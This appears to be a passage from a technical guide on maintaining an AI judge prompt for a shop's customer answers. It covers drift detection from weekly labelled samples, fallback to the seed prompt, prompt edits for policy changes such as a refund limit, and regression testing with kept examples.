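The shop needs a regular supply of labels for current answers, because it can't detect drift from old ones. Its reviewers could mark a random sample each week, but small samples cause false alarms. Suppose the judge's true accuracy is steady at 84%, and the developer starts a new search whenever the judge scores 70% or less on the week's sample. Chance alone would trigger a search in about 9% of weeks with samples of 20 answers, and in fewer than 1% with samples of 50.

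If accuracy falls, the developer should run the seed prompt on the same recent answers before starting a search. If the seed is clearly better, the developer can go back to it at once. On the Split streams, returning to the seed would have cut the judge's error roughly in half between turns 266 and 417. Rubric Synthesis compared its new rubrics only with the current one, so it couldn't return to the seed. Including the seed among the candidates in every search would fix this and takes little extra work. If both prompts have become less accurate by about the same amount, the new answers may be harder, and returning to the seed won't help.

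A new search makes sense when recent errors have something in common that the prompt doesn't cover. The developer should put recent answers in both the feedback set and the selection set. Otherwise, the search could choose a prompt for January based on its results in November. Some older answers should stay in the selection set if the shop expects those conditions to return.

When a policy change is known, it is better to edit the prompt directly instead. If the shop extends its refund limit from 30 days to 60, a person can change the number in the prompt the same day. The old labels also need correcting, because it is now right to approve a refund for the kettle bought 41 days ago. If that answer is still labelled "fail", the next search may bring back the old limit.

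Before any new prompt goes into use, the developer should also retest old examples, since correcting recent errors can break verdicts that used to be right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends model judges for this kind of regression testing of AI applications, provided that people have checked them against human labels. When the judge itself has changed, the old human labels have to provide the check. The most useful examples to keep are:

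- answers that earlier rewrites corrected, such as late refunds
- rare but costly failures, which a weekly sample may miss
- good answers that an earlier, stricter prompt wrongly failed
- a random sample of ordinary answers from earlier months

The developer should read every verdict in this collection that changes from right to wrong. Most of the answers were included because they are difficult, so the final accuracy test still needs a fresh random sample of current answers.
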